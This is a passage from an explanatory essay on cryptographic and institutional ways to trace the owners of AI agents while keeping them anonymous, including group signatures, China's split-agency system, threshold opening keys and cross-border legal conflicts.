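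Suppose the 1,000 clients sign their requests this way, and one of them sends a hotel guest a fake demand for card details through the hotel's message form. The hotel gives the opener the signed message. If the opener considers the complaint justified, it opens that signature and identifies client 412 as the sender. The other 999 clients stay anonymous, and so do client 412's other requests.

In the version that *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) sets out, the opener also produces a proof of the signer's name that the hotel and others can check. In a secure scheme, the opener can trace any valid signature a member makes, and nobody can make one that opens to two different members. *Lacan* (2026) uses *traceable* signatures to hold people accountable in anonymous networks. With these, the manager can also release a value that can be used to find all of one member's signatures. The hotel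 could then find everything else client 412 sent without identifying anyone else.

This is far more exact than searching a model provider's logs for planted markers, but it works only if the agent provided a signature. The name is also only as reliable as the anchor's checks. Client 412 may be a shell company, or an honest firm whose key somebody stole.

### Who opens a signature, and under which law

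The opener can prove mathematically that it named the right member, but not that it had a good reason to do so. If the anchor does the opening, it may give in to pressure from an important customer or from a government that can shut it down. It could also open signatures without the members ever knowing.

China has built a national system that divides the power to identify the person behind an agent between two government bodies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as due for public launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents are theirs. The State Information Center can link an agent to a pseudonym but doesn't know whose pseudonym it is. Businesses that deal with the agent have neither piece of information. To name the person, a legal authority has to compel both bodies separately.

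The system doesn't use group signatures and relies on two organisations, rather than cryptography, to keep the records separate. This protects people against companies and against one agency acting alone, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a state with power over both bodies can combine the records. They argue that compelling two agencies at least leaves a record at each, but the state would keep those records, and the person might never see them. They also set a rule-of-law test for such systems and decline to say whether China passes it. Some of them work for organisations that run the system, and their paper has no data from its use.

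A stricter design would split the opening key mathematically so that, for example, any three of five organisations must cooperate to use it. He and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect anyone from the state if all the organisations are in one country. Spreading them across five countries solves this, though it creates another problem.

Suppose the tenants' group is in a country that protects tests for discrimination, and the landlord is in one that treats them as unauthorised access. A court in the landlord's country orders the opener, in a third country, to name the group. If the opener complies with every foreign court, the group has only as much anonymity as the least protective country allows. If it complies with none, the guest who lost money to client 412 may have no way to find out who was responsible. If it judges each case itself, a private organisation decides which countries'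 laws to respect. With five key holders, the guest might have to persuade three of them, under three legal systems, to recover a few hundred euros.

He and colleagues predict that agent economies will split between legal systems that meet their rule-of-law condition and those that don't. That seems plausible, because a hotel in Lisbon has little reason to rely on a promise of traceability if only a foreign ministry can act on it.

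### What each side can answer

Supporters of identification can reply that rate limits address harm from large numbers of requests, but a single request can send a false homicide tip or publish an attack on a volunteer, and ABA would allow a hundred. He and colleagues add that a victim can watch an anonymous agent "in perfect detail and still have no defendant". Like Chan and colleagues, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for traceable identity so that somebody can intervene when an agent malfunctions. Under ABA, a hotel could throttle a faulty agent but couldn't tell its owner to fix it.

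Defenders of anonymity can answer that people like MJ Rathbun's operator wouldn't have identified themselves anyway, so mandatory identifiers would mostly expose people who follow the rules, including the tenants' group. A hotel that wants someone to hold responsible can ask for Ana's name when she books, and doesn't need it while her agent compares prices.

This last answer is persuasive for reading public pages, where the main harm is too much traffic and a limit deals with it directly. It is much weaker for actions that affect somebody else, such as sending a message or submitting a form, because a single request can do the damage and the victim may need to find whoever was responsible. Cloudflare wants large crawlers to identify themselves and people's assistants to stay anonymous. But Ana's assistant searches for a room and sends the hotel her booking in the same visit, so a rule based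 on the action would suit it better than one based on the type of visitor.

Sites can't yet choose ABA. The draft expires on 20 January 2027 unless its authors renew it, and no working group backs it. The IETF has set up a mailing list for MoLE, where engineers can discuss the underlying design.
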